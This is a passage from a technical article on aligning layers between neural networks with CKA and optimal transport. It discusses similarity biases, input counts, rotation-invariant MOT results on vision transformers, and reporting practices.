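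The size of a brain region also affects its similarity score. In these scans, V1 had 997 voxels on average and the left fusiform face area had 112. Random data of these sizes would score about .76 and .37 when compared with a very wide network layer.

One can also test a layer alignment easily by shuffling the inputs of one network, recomputing the similarity matrix and running the alignment again. If the new alignment looks much like the original, the original probably comes from the bias. Murphy and colleagues also found that the difference between the original and shuffled scores roughly equaled the debiased score.

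Shuffling does not detect similarity that comes from the inputs. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will probably produce similar activations in many layers, even in an untrained network. Comparing each network with an untrained copy of the other would give a rough estimate of how much of the similarity comes from training.

#### How many inputs are enough

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how many ImageNet images it takes for similarity scores between vision models to stabilize. Linear CKA needed about 10,000. A version of CKA that focuses on inputs with very similar activations needed 30,000, because it depends more on which images are sampled.

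CLAFusion's VGG and ResNet experiments use 200 inputs, far below either number. However, an alignment may need fewer inputs than an exact score does, because it depends only on differences between scores.

### Long runs of similar layers

If a network carries one dominant direction through many of its layers, those layers will have almost the same CKA with each other. Transformers could easily do this through their residual stream. The result would look like the runs of nearly identical layers that Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found in very deep or wide image classifiers.

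When two networks both have such a run, the similarity matrix contains a rectangle whose entries are all about equal. In a rectangle of 10 by 20 layers, 92,378 shortest warping paths run from corner to corner, and all have about the same total score. Balanced transport does not constrain the order of the layers either, so tiny differences in similarity could make it match them in reverse.

A measure that gives less weight to the dominant direction may break the tie. One could remove that direction from both networks, or rescale the neurons to equal variance, and then recompute the alignment. Either step involves a choice about what counts as similar, because the dominant direction may carry something the network uses. If the alignment inside the rectangle changes completely, it is safer to report that the two runs of layers correspond as a whole and leave the individual matches undecided.

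### Matching neurons or allowing rotations

CKA does not change when a layer's activations are rotated, but the neuron-level cost in Multi-Level Optimal Transport (MOT) does. Suppose a layer has 1,024 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and a rotation spreads each of them evenly over 1,024 new ones. The rotated layer contains the same information, and its CKA with the original is 1. But no new neuron has a correlation above about .03 with any original neuron, so MOT's cost for matching the two layers is about .97, almost as high as for unrelated layers.

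This matters for transformers, because earlier work cited by Shah and Khosla found that the directions of the residual stream have no special meaning. They therefore tested a version of MOT that allows rotations. For each pair of layers, it looks for a rotation R and a neuron plan Q that make

‖XR − YQᵀ‖²

as small as possible, where X and Y are the activations of the two layers. It improves Q and R in turn, then uses the remaining error as the cost of matching the two layers.

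Both versions were tested on ten pairs of vision transformers from two families, DINOv2 and ViT-MAE, using 20,000 images. The table shows how well each method reconstructed held-out activations. The last two columns give the hierarchy score, which is 1 when all matched layers are at the same relative depth.

| | MOT | Greedy | MOT, rotations | Greedy, rotations | Hierarchy, MOT | Hierarchy, MOT with rotations |
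|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DINOv2 Small – ViT-MAE Base** | .289 | .301 | .600 | .526 | 1.00 | .85 |
| **ViT-MAE Base – DINOv2 Large** | .577 | .624 | .732 | .283 | .96 | .90 |
| **ViT-MAE Base – DINOv2 Giant** | .202 | .180 | .580 | .293 | .60 | .91 |
| **ViT-MAE Base – ViT-MAE Huge** | .149 | .417 | .788 | .571 | .68 | .83 |
| **Average of all ten pairs** | .373 | .399 | .702 | .446 | .87 | .89 |

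MOT scores higher than greedy matching in all ten pairs with rotations, but in only five without them. Its average score also nearly doubles with rotations, though the higher scores may partly reflect the more flexible map rather than better layer matches.

Shah and Khosla write that allowing rotations consistently gives clean correspondences between layers. Their hierarchy scores support this only for the worst cases. Rotations raised the score in three pairs, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one. The range narrowed from .60–1.00 to .83–.95, so the results became more even but not generally cleaner.

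The alignment can depend heavily on the cost. For DINOv2 Small and ViT-MAE Base, which both have 12 layers, the neuron-level cost matched every layer to the layer with the same number. With the rotation-based cost, matched layers were on average more than one and a half layers apart, even though the models and the algorithm were the same. There is no known correct alignment to check these results against.

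#### Why greedy matching failed with rotations

Greedy matching with rotations has a hierarchy score of exactly .50 in all ten pairs. A matching gets this score when every layer of one network matches the first layer of the other, or when every layer matches its last layer.

The cost probably explains this. Since a rotation doesn't change the size of X, the error equals

‖X‖² + ‖YQᵀ‖² − 2 × (the sum of the products of matching entries of XR and YQᵀ)

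The second term depends mainly on how large the activations in Y are. If activations grow steadily with depth, one layer at the end of the network can have the lowest error for every partner. Greedy matching can't cancel the second term, but balanced transport cancels most of it, and all of the first term, because both act like constants added to the rows and columns of the cost matrix.

The comparison with rotations is therefore biased against greedy matching. Dividing the activations by their overall size first, as CKA does, would make the comparison fairer.

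Choosing the right layer can matter, though. When Shah and Khosla kept only each layer's strongest partner in the plan with rotations, the average score was still .677, compared with .446 for greedy matching. Both methods then use one partner per layer, so most of MOT's lead here comes from which layers it matches rather than from blending several of them.

The version with rotations was judged to need too much compute for language models, so it was tested on only one pair. The transport plans for language models therefore use the neuron-level cost, even though these models also have a residual stream. Some of the crossings between the Llama and Qwen models may come from rotated activations rather than a real difference in layer order.

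### Tests with a known answer

One way to choose a similarity measure is to test it on networks whose matching layers are known. In the 2019 test by Kornblith and colleagues, linear CKA found the corresponding layer almost every time, and the older measures mostly failed. That is a good reason to prefer CKA to them, but the test used a ten-layer classifier, and CKA may not distinguish the layers of a network with long runs of similar ones.

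Shah and Khosla ran another such test on brain scans. Besides neuron-level transport, they tried greedy matching with linear regression and with representational similarity analysis, which compares the two tables of distances between inputs. They report that neither recovered the correct regions. But they don't give hierarchy scores for either, so it is hard to say whether these measures did worse than neuron-level transport, which got most regions right.

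They also aligned the training histories of two copies of Pythia-14M, a small language model, trained from different random seeds. Each history consists of 154 saved versions, and versions from the same training step should match. Balanced transport found roughly this order, but greedy matching with the same costs did not. Greedy matching repeatedly chooses any version that has a low cost with almost every version of the other copy, whereas balanced transport cancels that advantage.

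Pythia-14M is available with more than one seed, so the 2019 test could also be run on the layers of a language model. The test could usefully compare ordinary CKA, debiased CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap and the two MOT costs.

### One algorithm, several measures

Only a few studies have changed the similarity measure while keeping the alignment algorithm fixed. Nguyen and colleagues tried three cost functions on the digit classifiers and got nearly the same alignments, but one of the functions used only the layers' widths, and CKA is also biased towards wide layers.

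Comparing MOT with and without rotations is a better example because it covers ten pairs of models and the plans did change. However, the two versions also differ in how they compare neurons. One uses correlations and the other uses a squared error, and only the squared error depends on the size of the activations.

No published study seems to compare several similarity measures for warping paths or other order-preserving alignments of large language models. It is therefore unknown how often two sensible measures would produce different alignments. Testing this would add little computation, because most of the computation goes into running the models, and the same saved activations can be used for every measure.

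### What to report with an alignment

Anyone publishing an alignment should name the similarity measure and the formula that turns it into a cost, because 1 − CKA and the angle can give different results. With CKA, readers also need to know whether it was debiased, how many inputs it used and how wide the layers were.

How the tokens are combined also matters. Shah and Khosla average a language model's activations over all the tokens of a prompt. Suppose one token in every prompt has an activation of 1,000 in some direction and the other tokens have none. The average is then 100 for a prompt of ten tokens and 50 for a prompt of twenty. If both networks have such a token, CKA could be high mainly because both networks' averages depend on prompt length. Using prompts of equal length or leaving out that token would prevent this.

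It helps to repeat the alignment with a measure that has different weaknesses. Linear CKA and debiased CKA both weight dominant directions heavily, so agreement between them is weaker evidence for an alignment than agreement between debiased CKA and a nearest-neighbour score. Anchors make some agreement automatic, so a fair comparison excludes them and checks whether the two alignments depart from matching by relative depth in the same places.
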